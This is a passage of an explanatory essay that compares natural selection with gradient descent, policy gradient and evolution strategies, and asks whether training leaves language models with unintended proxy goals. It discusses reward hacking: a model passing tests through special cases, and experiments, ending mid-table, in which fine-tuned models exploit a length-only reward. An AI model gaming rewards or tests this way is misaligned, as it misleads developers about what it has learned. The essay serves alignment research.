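The two rules also differ in how they affect equally successful behaviours. The replicator equation preserves their initial ratio. Barzdukas and colleagues prove that under ordinary policy gradient, the ratio keeps shifting towards the behaviour that starts out more common for as long as worse behaviours remain.

The maze gives a sense of the size of this effect. Suppose a single model seeks the door with probability 15%, seeks red things with probability 5% and wanders otherwise. Both kinds of seeking earn a reward of 1 and wandering earns nothing. Solving the two equations until wandering has fallen to 1% gives:

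| | Seeks doors | Seeks red things | Wanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 15% | 5% | 80% |
| After the replicator rule | 74.3% | 24.8% | 1% |
| After ordinary policy gradient | 96.5% | 2.5% | 1% |

A 3-to-1 lead has become nearly 39 to 1, although both goals earned the same reward throughout. The behaviours a model has before reinforcement learning therefore matter even more than the comparison with natural selection suggests. Whether this helps or hurts alignment depends on whether the intended goal or a proxy is more common at the start.

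Barzdukas and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning selects among ready-made behaviours in this way. They trained Gemma 3 1B, a small language model from Google, to imitate two characters answering multiple-choice questions. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B. Bob does the reverse. At first the model answered as each character about half the time. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning to A-labelled questions only, rewarding correct answers. After this, the model answered as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A-labelled questions and fell from 40% to zero on B-labelled ones, although the underlying questions were the same.

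Another of their experiments happens to match the proportions in the maze. It used three characters. One with an 80% share answered only questions labelled 2024, one with 15% answered those up to 2025, and one with 5% answered those up to 2026. Training on 2025 questions rewards the 15% and 5% characters equally. The trained model improved on 2025 questions but still did badly on 2026 ones, so the 15% character had prevailed over the 5% one. This does not confirm that its lead grew, because the researchers scored only the model's most likely response, and the results would have looked much the same if the ratio had stayed at 3 to 1.

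The theorem also covers a simpler case than the experiments. In the theorem, each behaviour has an independent score, whereas a real network's behaviours share parameters. The experiments used GRPO, a policy-gradient method that divides rewards by their spread within a group of attempts. With very large groups, that division alone would raise the growth of the 1% behaviour from 0.0002 to about 0.002, which is still a fifth of the replicator rate.

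### From random mutation to gradient steps

Policy gradient methods already use a gradient. Other proofs start with blind mutation and show when selection among mutants follows a gradient, even though the process never computes one.

The simplest version has one parent, whose genome is a list of continuous numbers. The parent produces an exact copy and a mutant, and one of the two lines eventually replaces the other. Suppose the genome has two numbers, drawn as a position on a map, and fitness rises by 1 for each unit travelled east. Mutations have length 0.1 and are equally likely to point east, west, north or south. The mutant's probability of winning is one half plus its fitness advantage. This probability is 0.6 for an eastward mutation, 0.4 for a westward one and 0.5 for the other two. Among the winning mutants, 30% point east, 20% west, 25% north and 25% south. The northward and southward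 steps cancel, so the average winning step is 0.01 units due east, in the direction of the fitness gradient.

The same cancellation works for genomes of any fixed length. If a mutation is tiny, its fitness advantage depends only on how far it moves the genome in the direction of the gradient. Sideways movements don't affect fitness and are equally likely in opposite directions, so they cancel on average. The argument requires a fixed fitness function, a continuous genome, and mutations that are equally likely in every direction and so small that the slope does not change along them.

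Larger populations fit the argument if each mutation spreads to everyone or dies out before the next appears. Sexual populations can fit it even with many mutations spreading at once, if genes mix through the entire population, so that every mutation ends up universal or extinct, and if the mutations are too small to change one another's advantage. This extension is a sketch rather than a full proof. Real mutations also change discrete letters of DNA, and some changes arise more often than others, which biases the average step towards the more common changes.

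Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, obtain a precise step size. They change every parameter of a network by a random amount with average zero and variance σ². If the loss U does not rise, they keep the change. If it rises by ΔU, they keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β makes the rule stricter. With no rejections, the average step would be zero. Rejections remove some of the harmful changes, which make up half of the total, and what remains is

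average step = −(βσ²/2)∇U

This is gradient descent with a step size of βσ²/2, and it doesn't require a population. If the rule rejects every harmful change, the average step still points down the gradient, but its length no longer depends on how steep the slope is.

In simulations, Whitelam and colleagues trained a network of 7,489 parameters to reproduce a sine wave, rejecting every harmful change. The average of 100 such runs was almost the same network as the one gradient descent produced. But in a test on a smaller network with β set to 1,000, individual runs bore little resemblance to gradient descent, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. Smaller mutations would not make such runs less noisy, because they take more steps to cover the same distance and the random parts accumulate. Human evolution happened once, so a theorem about averages over many repetitions gives limited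 guidance about it.

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, start instead from a population genetics model. They assume organisms with a single copy of each gene, strong selection, and mutations rare enough that each succeeds or fails by itself. Their algorithm tries N random changes of limited size and keeps the best. At close range a smooth fitness surface looks like a tilted plane, so the best point within a short distance lies directly uphill. As N grows without limit, the best of the N changes approaches that point. This match is closer than an agreement between averages, because with enough trials nearly every individual step goes close to directly uphill.

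Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that getting within even 30 degrees of the gradient takes an unrealistic number of trials once a network has more than about 100 parameters. They argue that a large network has many directions that improve it, so a small population can find one without coming close to the full gradient. Their measurements support this, since the random changes that improved their network were as unrelated in direction as any random pair. But an algorithm that improves a network by stepping in unrelated directions is not approximating a gradient step, so its success is not evidence for the equivalence.

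### Grimmer's condition on genetic drift

Grimmer objects that the acceptance rule used by Whitelam and colleagues comes from physics, where β is an inverse temperature, and has no basis in population genetics. Grimmer's proof considers a cluster of asexual organisms whose genotypes form a bell curve with variance V. Selection moves the centre of the cluster by V times the gradient of log fitness, as in the Lande equation. Mutation is equal in all directions and adds a fixed μ² to the variance each generation.

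If nothing else happened, the cluster would spread until its members were on quite different slopes and the calculation failed. Grimmer therefore narrows attention to a randomly chosen smaller bell curve inside the cluster. Its centre will usually lie some distance from the centre of the whole, and this random displacement is genetic drift. The variance of the displacement, W, has to equal the variance removed:

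W = μ² − (V in the next generation − V now)

Suppose μ² is 0.01. Keeping V at 0.05 requires drift with a variance W of 0.01, while shrinking V to 0.04 in one generation requires a W of 0.02. V cannot grow by more than 0.01 per generation, because W cannot be negative. Since V is also the step size, a training run that lowers its step size must add more noise to simulate evolution faithfully.

Grimmer proves that many gradient methods qualify once they include this noise. The proof requires asexual reproduction, a cluster that is small compared with the curvature of the fitness surface, and fitness that does not depend on how common other genotypes are. The environment can vary at random between generations, which resembles training on random samples of data. But ordinary training does not add the drift that the condition requires.

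The simulation also differs in that it follows only one lineage, chosen at random at every step. Reconstructing the whole population would require following many lineages and weighting each by the fitness it accumulated. A single training run corresponds to one unweighted lineage, whereas living species descend disproportionately from lineages with large weights.

### Whether a shared direction is enough

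Most of these results concern only the average direction of a step, and one can reasonably object that this is not enough to make two processes equivalent. In stochastic gradient descent, the noise comes from the random choice of training examples. Suppose every example pushes two parameters in the same direction, up half the time and down half the time. The average gradient for both is zero, yet training always moves them together. Symmetric mutations would move them in opposite directions as often as in the same direction. The simplest proof also constrains the step size only by requiring that a greater advantage not make a mutant less likely to win. On this view, the two processes have been shown to share only local improvement and some randomness.

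Defenders of the comparison can reply that selection steps point up the slope on average, which is a stronger similarity than both processes merely combining randomness with improvement. Step sizes and noise also differ between plain gradient descent, momentum and Adam, and people rarely think that conclusions about alignment depend on which of these a developer picks.

The reply holds when one behaviour scores better than another, because selection and gradient descent both tend to strengthen the better one, whatever their noise looks like. But the goals in the inner-goals argument score equally well in training, so neither process has a difference in score to act on. Noise, which differs between the two processes, can then help determine which goal emerges.

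### Survival of the flattest and flat minima

Noise can nevertheless push both natural selection and gradient descent toward flatter optima. At high mutation rates, a slightly less fit genotype that tolerates mutation better can displace the fittest one. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest", because the winning genotype sits on a broad, low peak instead of a sharp, high one.

Suppose type A leaves 3 offspring and type B leaves 2.5. Any mutation kills an offspring of A, but only one mutation in ten kills an offspring of B. If 10% of offspring mutate, A has 2.7 survivors and B has 2.48. If 40% mutate, A has 1.8 and B has 2.4. B has more survivors than A when the mutation rate exceeds about 18%.

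The counterpart in machine learning is a flat minimum, a setting of the parameters where small changes barely increase the loss. Random jitter raises the loss more at a sharp minimum than at a flat one, just as mutation lowers fitness more on a sharp peak. Researchers have often found that the noise in stochastic gradient descent tends to lead it to flat minima. This parallel carries over even if the two kinds of noise have different distributions, because it needs only repeated random disturbance and a penalty for fragility.

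Many researchers expected networks at flat minima to cope better with new data. Kucharavy and colleagues propose, by analogy with evolution, that flatness mainly reflects redundancy, or having several ways to recognise the same pattern. They trained networks on eight of the ten handwritten digits and introduced the other two later. The networks at flatter minima withstood corrupted images better but did not learn the new digits faster. This evidence comes from one simple task. The flatter networks had also trained with parts of their input and internal signals randomly switched off, which could itself explain their resistance to corruption.

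Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, find a related effect when individuals encounter different environments. In their model, each individual draws one environment at random in every generation, much as each training step draws a small batch of examples. A genotype that does well in some environments and badly in others leaves a more variable number of descendants. In a finite population, selection tends to favour genotypes with steadier numbers, even if their average fitness is somewhat lower. In simulations with 128 individuals, the population contained more generalists and flatter genotypes than one evolving in the averaged environment. The effect was strongest at intermediate population sizes.

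This looks promising for alignment, since a goal that works in every environment sounds like what a developer wants. But an example that Ferretti and colleagues use to introduce the problem also shows a limit. One feature has a strength of 2 everywhere. Two others have a strength of 5, but each appears in only one of the two training settings, and neither appears in the test setting. A predictor that gives equal weight to the two strong features scores about 3.5 in both training settings and zero in the test. Because its training results don't vary, a preference for steady performance gives no reason to reject it. Similarly, in the red door example, varying the mazes helps only if some of the doors are another colour.

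### What the assumptions remove

The proofs work by setting aside much of what happens in living populations. The omissions matter to different degrees.

Fixed fitness functions exclude cases in which success depends on what others do. In rock-paper-scissors, the more common a move is, the more profitable its counter becomes, so under the replicator equation the mix of moves cycles and has no maximum to approach. The inner-goals argument does not depend on such interactions, because people can want sugar more than descendants whether or not fitness depended on their neighbours. Arguments about models that compete with one another do depend on them, as do arguments about a grader that developers keep updating in response to the model. For those arguments, the replicator equation with changing payoffs is a better guide than the proofs.

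Proofs that assume genes mix throughout the population, or that follow only one line of descent, leave out speciation. A real population spread over a complicated fitness surface may split into groups that climb different peaks. Neither the inner-goals argument nor the capability-jump argument relies on such splits, because both concern a single lineage, and a training run normally produces one network.

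Conflict within the genome is also missing. Some stretches of DNA copy themselves to new positions, and some genes get into more than half of an animal's sperm or eggs, even when this harms the animal. The two main arguments don't depend on such conflict either. Parameters do not reproduce, so anyone who used genomic conflict to suggest that part of a network could preserve itself at the expense of the whole would need to propose a separate mechanism.

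The most important omission is learning during life. A fitness function can include the effects of learning, since a genome that builds a good learner will on average leave more descendants. But the proofs describe only how selection improves the genome, not what the organism learns or comes to want. The capability-jump argument depends on what the organism learns, and the inner-goals argument does in part, since human desires develop through experience as well as inheritance. A proof that equates genomes with network parameters cannot show whether a trained network is more like a genome or more like the brain that a genome helps to build.

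## How much one step can learn: computed gradients and random mutation

Random mutation and selection can move in the same average direction as gradient descent but still learn far less from each step. They differ in credit assignment, or working out which parts of a system caused a good or bad result. Critics of the arguments from evolution often emphasize this difference, arguing that a process that can trace an error to its source should not leave bad proxies in place as natural selection did.

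### Credit for a parameter and credit for an organism

Backpropagation starts from the error and works back through the network. For example, a network might have two layers with one parameter each. The first multiplies the input by u, and the second multiplies the result by v. If u = 1, v = 3 and the input is 2, the first layer outputs 2 and the second outputs 6. If the correct answer is 10, the squared error is 16.

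A small increase in the final output would lower the loss at a rate of 8. Increasing v raises the output at a rate of 2, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 8 × 2 = 16. Increasing u raises the first layer's output at a rate of 2, and the second layer triples that increase, so it lowers the loss at a rate of 8 × 2 × 3 = 48. Gradient descent therefore moves u three times as far as v.

In a deeper network, the calculation for each layer reuses the result for the layer above, so one backward pass can compute a separate derivative for every parameter with roughly twice the computation needed to produce the output. Testing the parameters one at a time would take at least one run of the network for each.

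Selection has no such procedure. The number of a wolf's pups that survive depends on its legs, eyesight, immune system and luck together. If a wolf has a helpful variant for legs and a harmful one for eyesight, that number reflects their combined effect. Sexual reproduction gradually separates the variants by shuffling genes into new combinations. After many litters, the leg variant has occurred alongside both good and bad eyesight, and its own average effect begins to influence how common it becomes. In a population of 10,000, however, chance still largely determines the fate of a mutation that changes fitness by much less than one part in 10,000.

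### The accuracy of random trials

Suppose someone trains a network of N parameters without computing gradients. They change all the parameters at random, measure how much the score improves, and repeat this n times from the same starting point. They then average the n changes, weighting each by its improvement.

Each random change has one component along the gradient and N − 1 components at right angles to it, all of typical size 1. If the changes are small, only the component along the gradient affects the score. The weighting therefore preserves this component, which averages 1 however many trials there are. The sideways components have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a combined length of about √((N − 1)/n). The cosine of the angle between the average and the true gradient, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for a right angle, is then

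cosine ≈ 1 / √(1 + (N − 1)/n) ≈ √(n/N)

where the last step assumes far fewer trials than parameters. With 30 trials and a billion parameters, the cosine is about 0.00017.

| Trials averaged, for a billion parameters | Cosine with the gradient | Sideways movement per unit of useful movement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00003 | 32,000 |
| 30 | 0.00017 | 5,800 |
| 1 million | 0.03 | 32 |
| 1 billion | 0.71 | 1 |

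Thirty trials per step is a realistic number. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2025) used that many to fine-tune language models with billions of parameters. *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* (Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2026) calculates that a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

Copying only the best trial, which is closer to what selection does, gives a worse direction than averaging all the trials. The best of 30 random changes typically has a component of about 2 along the gradient, so its cosine with the gradient is about 2/√N. Averaging all 30 gives a cosine of about 5.5/√N.

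The errors shrink relative to the progress as steps accumulate, because useful movements add up while sideways ones partly cancel. If the gradient kept the same direction for 500 steps, the ratio of 15,000 to 1 would fall to about 680 to 1. Evolution has had a very large number of generations to benefit from this. Although a single step learns little, the calculation sets no limit on what a long series of steps can achieve.

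### Why fine-tuning can tolerate a poor direction

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Just Forward Passes*, Malladi, Gao and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter model with a single random direction per step. On 7 of 11 tasks, the result came within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning or beat it. On this arithmetic, random trials should be useless for a model that large. The paper shows that, without further assumptions, the sideways noise forces the trainer to cut the step size by a factor of about N/n, which slows progress by the same factor. That would be a slowdown of about 13 billion, but the method took 20,000 steps where ordinary fine-tuning took 625, or 32 times as many.

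Their explanation is that most sideways movement does no harm. Moving sideways lowers the score only if the surface curves downwards in that direction. If the gradient has length 1, the useful part of each step has length 0.01, and there are 30 trials, each step gains about 0.01 from useful movement. In Dailey and colleagues' model, the expected loss from sideways movement is the total curvature multiplied by 0.01²/60. If each of a billion directions has a curvature of 1, the loss is about 1,700, far more than the gain. If only 100 directions have that curvature and the rest are flat, the loss is about 0.00017, less than 2% of the gain.

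Low effective dimension narrows the gap in progress by making the errors harmless. It doesn't improve the direction itself, so the cosine is equally tiny in both cases. Malladi and colleagues measure effective dimension by effective rank, the total curvature divided by the curvature of the steepest direction, which is 100 in the favourable case. They prove that when the effective rank is low, the slowdown depends on it instead of on the number of parameters.

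They did not measure the effective rank of their models, which would have taken too much computation. Their evidence that it is low is indirect. Earlier studies had found that fine-tuning can succeed while adjusting fewer than 200 numbers, and in their own experiments, adjusting fewer parameters hardly sped up training. Their method also failed unless a prompt made the new task resemble text prediction, which fits the idea that earlier training had prepared the model for the task. *Learning a Zeroth-Order Optimizer for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (2025) extends the theory by giving each block of parameters its own effective rank and its own size of random change.

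*Hyper-ES* (2026) argues that the problem remains, because random changes to all the parameters are nearly at right angles to the best direction and repeated updates can carry a model far from where it started. It proposes searching a much smaller space built from known directions of improvement. Dailey and colleagues agree about the angle but found steady progress anyway, so the disagreement is mostly about how much the drift matters. Changes that don't affect performance on Sudoku puzzles, one of their training tasks, may still affect other things the model does.

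The success of random mutation in fine-tuning also seems to depend on prior training. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) found that training a language model from scratch without gradients required large populations. Natural selection lacked the advantage of prior training, because nothing had pretrained the first genomes.

### Bits per generation

We can also compare the two processes by counting information. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If two parents have 16 children and only 2 survive, selection has picked one-eighth of them, which is 3 bits because 2³ = 8. Yudkowsky repeats this argument in *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, but according to an addendum, simulations of a sexually reproducing population did not match the post's conclusions.

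The argument goes back to the geneticist Motoo Kimura, whose paper *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution* (1961) tied the rate at which a population gains genetic information to the fitness it gives up while a better gene variant replaces a worse one. Kimura estimated that higher animals had accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the Cambrian began, or one bit every five years.

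Sex may allow much faster gains. The physicist David MacKay modelled a population in which many genes each add a little to fitness. Suppose there are 10,000 such genes, and each individual has the helpful version of about half. The number of helpful versions per individual then varies around 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50. If only the better half of the population reproduces, the next generation averages about 40 more helpful versions each, and reshuffling the genes restores most of the variation for another round. If each helpful version counts as a bit, halving the population once has gained 40 bits. In this model, the gain grows with the square root of the number of genes. The model assumes that genes contribute separately to fitness, but real genes often change one another's effects.

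Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) prove a more general limit in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*. They measure information by how far selection shifts the probabilities of evolutionary outcomes from what they would be under chance alone. The information gained per generation cannot exceed the population size times the number of selected parents per offspring times the variation in fitness, measured in bits. For a population of 10,000 with two selected parents per offspring and a modest variation of 0.03 bits, the limit is 600 bits per generation. At that rate, selection could specify a tenth of the human genome in a million generations.

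Hledík and colleagues think this is unlikely to have happened. Populations approach the limit only when selection acts weakly on many genes at once. Strong selection mostly affects how quickly a variant spreads, rather than whether it eventually takes over the population. Changing conditions can also reverse earlier gains.

In an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that natural selection learned a handful of bits per generation in our ancestors. This agrees with the early calculations, but the newer theorem allows a figure a hundred times higher.

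Counting the selected parts of a genome doesn't settle how much information selection has created, either. Peck and Waxman (2025), in *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?*, describe a model in which every gene site affects the value of every other. A random genome of 5 million sites stops evolving after about 17 helpful mutations because every further single change would be harmful. Selection now protects all 5 million sites, so counting them at 2 bits each would give 10 million bits, even though nearly the whole sequence is still random.

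### Bits per training step

For text prediction, the natural measure of feedback is how improbable the correct answer was under the model's prediction. If the model gave the correct next word fragment a probability of one in eight, seeing that fragment provides 3 bits. A training step on a million fragments, at an average of 3 bits each, provides 3 million bits, which is 5,000 times the 600 bits in the generous biological example.

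This is also an upper bound. Much of the surprise comes from details that nobody could have predicted, such as the name a novelist gave to a character, and one small step captures only part of the rest. Backpropagation calculates the gradient from the batch of text and the current parameters, so the gradient cannot contain more information about the world than they do, however many entries it has. Even if the true figure is much lower, the comparison supports Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that a network can learn more from a thousand batches of text than a genome gains from a thousand generations of selection.

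### What fitness alone cannot teach

In *Evolvability* (2009), the computer scientist Leslie Valiant asks what selection could learn even with a great deal of time. He models evolution as a restricted form of learning from examples, in which a genome encodes a rule for responding to conditions and an ideal rule gives the best response to each condition. An organism's performance is its average success across the conditions it encounters. Mutation supplies a limited number of variants, and selection keeps those that perform well, but the genome receives no record of which response was wrong on which occasion.

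That missing record makes some rules impossible to evolve in a reasonable time. For example, an animal might encounter 50 yes-or-no conditions in every possible combination, and do best by fleeing when an odd number of the conditions in some hidden subset hold. This rule is called a parity function. If the animal's genome encodes the wrong subset, its response is right exactly half the time, whether the subset is wrong about one condition or 25. There are about a million billion subsets, and all but one have the same fitness, so selection can't favor a subset for being closer to the right one.

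The problem is easy to solve from individual examples. Each example gives one equation about the hidden subset, and a little over 50 random examples are usually enough to find it. *Evolution and Computational Learning Theory* (2013), a survey of Valiant's paper, gives the general result that no efficient method can learn parity functions from statistical queries, which return approximate averages over many examples. Fitness is an average of this kind, so parity functions cannot evolve efficiently either.

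Gradient descent can learn more than statistical queries can only when its steps preserve the details of individual examples. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) proves that gradient descent on small batches can always learn whatever statistical queries can. It can match any method of learning from examples if the gradients are precise enough for the batch size, but it does no better than statistical queries if they are too coarse. These theorems concern what a suitably designed network could learn, and parity may still be very hard for ordinary networks to learn.

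### Outcome rewards are closer to selection

Text prediction has the large advantage in information. In reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, a model may write 10,000 word fragments and receive a single pass or fail. That result carries at most one bit on average, and less if it is easy to predict. Each result carries a full bit when the model passes half the time, but an average of only 0.08 bits when it passes one time in a hundred.

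| Feedback | Information |
|---|---|
| 2 survivors out of 16 children | 3 bits per generation |
| Limit in the example from Hledík and colleagues | 600 bits per generation |
| 1,000 pass-or-fail attempts | At most 1,000 bits per training step |
| A million word fragments at 3 bits each | At most 3 million bits per training step |

GRPO spreads this thin feedback over a whole attempt. Suppose 2 attempts in a group of 8 pass. GRPO subtracts the group's average and divides by its standard deviation, so each pass scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Every fragment in an attempt then gets that attempt's score. If all 8 pass or all 8 fail, the model learns nothing from the group.

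Jiao, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Think Twice*, used this method to train a model that judges which of two answers is better. The model writes an analysis, re-examines the answers, and gives a verdict. Apart from a penalty for breaking the required format, the reward depends only on whether the verdict is right. A faulty analysis that happens to reach the right verdict therefore gets the same reward as a sound one. Similarly, a harmful gene variant spreads for a while if a successful wolf happens to carry it.

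The resemblance to selection is only partial, because backpropagation still works out how each parameter contributed to writing the attempt, even though the reward doesn't indicate which parts of the attempt led to success. *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues, 2026) argues that backpropagation does somewhat more. A language model's attention mechanism links each position in a text to earlier ones, so a correction to a late fragment also reaches the internal states that led up to it. The paper proves that, in a simplified model with continuous outputs, this signal matches on average how each state affects future reward. For real text the match is approximate, and it gets worse as the model's choices become less predictable. Useful and useless steps in a single attempt still share one score, and the match is an average over many attempts, which is also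 how selection separates a good gene from its neighbours.

Each outcome reward also applies to one known question, whereas an organism's number of descendants reflects its whole life. So outcome training falls between text prediction and natural selection, and is closer to natural selection in how much feedback each attempt provides.

Detailed scores can help even without backpropagation. Malladi and colleagues used their gradient-free method to train the same model on either the probability it gave to correct answers or accuracy alone. When classifying questions, the model was right 94.3% of the time if trained on probability and 68.6% if trained on accuracy. When classifying reviews as positive or negative, the difference was under one percentage point.

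### Whether better credit removes unwanted goals

The critics are right about any tendency that worsens a model's results in training. If a proxy sometimes leads to a wrong prediction, backpropagation adjusts the parameters responsible at once, even if the effect is far too small for selection to act on. Ancestral humans could have had many slightly wasteful desires that selection was too weak to remove, but a network trained on varied text can keep fewer such tendencies.

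Yudkowsky and Soares reply that both processes "blindly adjust inner parameters" to produce the required outward behaviour. If two goals produce identical behaviour throughout training, as in the maze with red doors, better credit assignment cannot distinguish between them.

A small calculation shows why. A network gives each object a score for how strongly to approach it:

score = a × (1 if it is a door) + c × (1 if it is red)

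The developers want a = 1 and c = 0, so that only doors matter. In training, every door is red and nothing else is. The correct score for a red door is 1, so the loss is (a + c − 1)², and any a and c that add up to 1 give zero loss. The gradient is 2(a + c − 1) for both a and c. Backpropagation has computed this correctly, because equal changes to a and c change the score of a red door equally.

If the loss does not decide between the two goals, the result depends on the starting point, how strongly the network represents each feature, and the optimizer. Because a and c move by the same amount, any initial difference between them persists. If the signal for redness is 2 instead of 1, the gradient for c is twice as large, and a given change in c also has twice the effect. Adam tends to make the steps more equal in size than plain gradient descent does.

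| Training setup | Final score for a blue door | Final score for a red object that isn't a door |
|---|---|---|
| Both parameters start at 0, equal signals | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a starts at 0.6 and c at 0, equal signals | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Both start at 0, redness signal twice as strong | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| The same, but with equal steps for both parameters | 0.33 | 0.67 |

All four networks have zero loss in training. Under selection on random mutations, the balance between a and c would also drift at random, because changes that raise a and lower c by the same amount don't affect the training score. Plain gradient descent never moves in that direction.

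Larger networks also tend towards solutions that are simple for them to represent, though Yudkowsky and Soares think natural selection favours simplicity more strongly. In either process, this tendency favours the intended goal only if that goal is simpler than its rivals. For example, redness may well be simpler to detect than a door.

Developers can break the tie by adding blue doors to the training data. Zero loss then requires a = 1 and c = 0, wherever training starts. Precise credit assignment helps here, but the speed of learning depends on how common the new examples are. In the version with equal signals and a step size of 0.1, if 1% of the examples are blue doors, the remaining error falls by nearly two-thirds every 1,000 steps. If one example in a million is a blue door, the same reduction takes about 10 million steps.

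The strength of the reply therefore depends on how often two goals produce identical behaviour. In text prediction this should happen rarely, because the loss depends on the exact probabilities at every position in a huge variety of text, and two networks that work differently will usually assign different probabilities somewhere. With an outcome reward, two goals can earn the same reward even if they produce different behaviour. For example, a model that fixes a program and a model that writes special cases to pass the tests get the same reward if both pass. A proxy can then survive training even when its effects on behaviour are visible, provided that it earns as much reward as the goal the developers intended.

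## Experiments that train networks by evolution and by gradients

A more direct way to compare the two processes is to train the same network twice, on the same task and with the same reward, changing only the optimiser. Any systematic difference in the results should then come from the optimiser or its settings. Researchers have recently done this with language models, but their experiments cover only fine-tuning, because gradient descent had already trained every model on text.

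### How evolution strategies work

The gradient-free method in these experiments is evolution strategies, which improve a single model by repeating five steps:

1. Make N copies of the model and add small random numbers to all the parameters of each copy.
2. Give every copy the same tasks and record its average score.
3. Standardise the scores by subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation.
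4. Multiply each copy's random changes by its standardised score, average the results, and move the original model a small distance in that direction.
5. Discard the copies and start again from the updated model.

In symbols,

new θ = θ + (α/N) Σ Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is the list of random changes to copy i, Zᵢ is its standardised score and α is the learning rate.

Suppose four copies score 2, 4, 4 and 6, so their standardised scores are about −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If the random change to one parameter was 0.5 in the worst copy and 1.2 in the best, the weighted average is (−1.4 × 0.5 + 1.4 × 1.2) / 4, or about 0.25, so the parameter goes up. The parameter would go up by the same amount even if it had no effect on the score and the best copy had done well for other reasons.

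This method differs from biological selection in several ways. Successful organisms pass on their genes, but here no mutated copy of the model survives. Even the worst copy contributes, because the update moves the model away from that copy's changes. There are no separate lineages to compete or recombine. The objective stays fixed, and the developer chooses the size of the mutations.

Evolution strategies are, though, closer to natural selection than policy gradient is in one respect, because each copy gets one score for everything it did. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two foraging animals that flee from a predator, only one of which remembers where the food was. Reinforcing the act of fleeing treats the two alike, but a score for their whole lives favours the one that remembers. The disadvantage is that a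 single score leaves out a lot of information. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) got good results in *DART-ES* with a variant that tracks how many copies solve each problem and adjusts the problem's weight accordingly.

The comparison with gradient descent began on much smaller networks. According to the literature review in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Zhang, Clune and Stanley trained an image network of about three million parameters in 2017 and found that evolution strategies performed nearly as well as gradient descent if the population was large enough. In 2018, Lehman and colleagues found that evolution strategies, more than gradient descent, favoured networks that still worked after small changes to their parameters, much as high mutation rates favour flat fitness peaks. This happens because evolution strategies maximise the average score of all the randomly changed copies.

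### Which method learns the task better

Earlier work typically used populations of 10,000 or more. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* used 30, which can be enough when most directions in a model's parameter space hardly affect the task. The researchers fine-tuned seven models from the Qwen and Llama families on Countdown, a puzzle in which the solver combines given numbers arithmetically to reach a target. For example, 100, 50, 6 and 3 can make 950 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. They compared evolution strategies with GRPO and with PPO, an older policy-gradient method, and gave each method the same number of scored attempts. They used the same evolution strategies settings for every model but tuned PPO and GRPO separately for each one, which should have favoured those two methods.

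| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO (groups of 30) | Evolution strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.7% | 14.2% | 14.8% | 37.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0% | 20.1% | 32.5% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 52.8% | 66.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% | 16.8% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 3.2% | 35.3% | 38.8% | 51.6% |
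| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 42.8% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

The smallest model solved only one puzzle in a thousand before training, so policy gradient had almost no successes to reinforce. The researchers suggest that random changes to the parameters could instead create a better model to learn from.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) reran the comparison with the same implementation of evolution strategies but a different implementation of GRPO. They trained two small models on Countdown and three sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons, mostly by three or four percentage points.

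The two papers' results differ mainly for GRPO. On Countdown, the Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 14.8% under GRPO in the earlier paper and 56.4% in the later one. The smallest Llama model went from 13.0% to 37.6%, while its result under evolution strategies hardly changed (16.8% and 15.2%). The later paper used a slightly different measure, peak accuracy during training, but that seems unlikely to explain such large gaps. For both models, GRPO's results differed more between the two laboratories than GRPO and evolution strategies differed within either laboratory.

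Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found evolution strategies and gradient-based training roughly equal on a model with 4 billion parameters. Evolution strategies scored 1.5 to 5.2 points higher on all four tasks after 300 steps, but were well behind on chemistry after 100. The safest reading is that both methods can learn these tasks about equally well, which makes their side effects easier to compare.

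### Exploiting the reward

A second experiment in *Evolution Strategies at Scale* tested whether the methods would exploit a badly designed reward. The researchers trained the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, using only two prompts. One was "3 + 5 =", with the reference answer "8". The other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the reference answer "No". The reward was

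reward = −|length of the response − length of the reference answer|

Nothing in this reward depends on being right. For the sum, any single character earns full marks.

The researchers ran each setting four times, for 1,000 steps, and then tested the models on eight new prompts, such as naming the capital of France. They also measured KL divergence, which is zero if a model's output probabilities match the original model's and grows as the two sets of probabilities differ more. GRPO can include a penalty for this divergence, but evolution strategies had no such penalty.

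| Method | Penalty | Mean reward (rescaled) | KL divergence | Exploited the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 | 0.861 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 | 1.354 | Sometimes |
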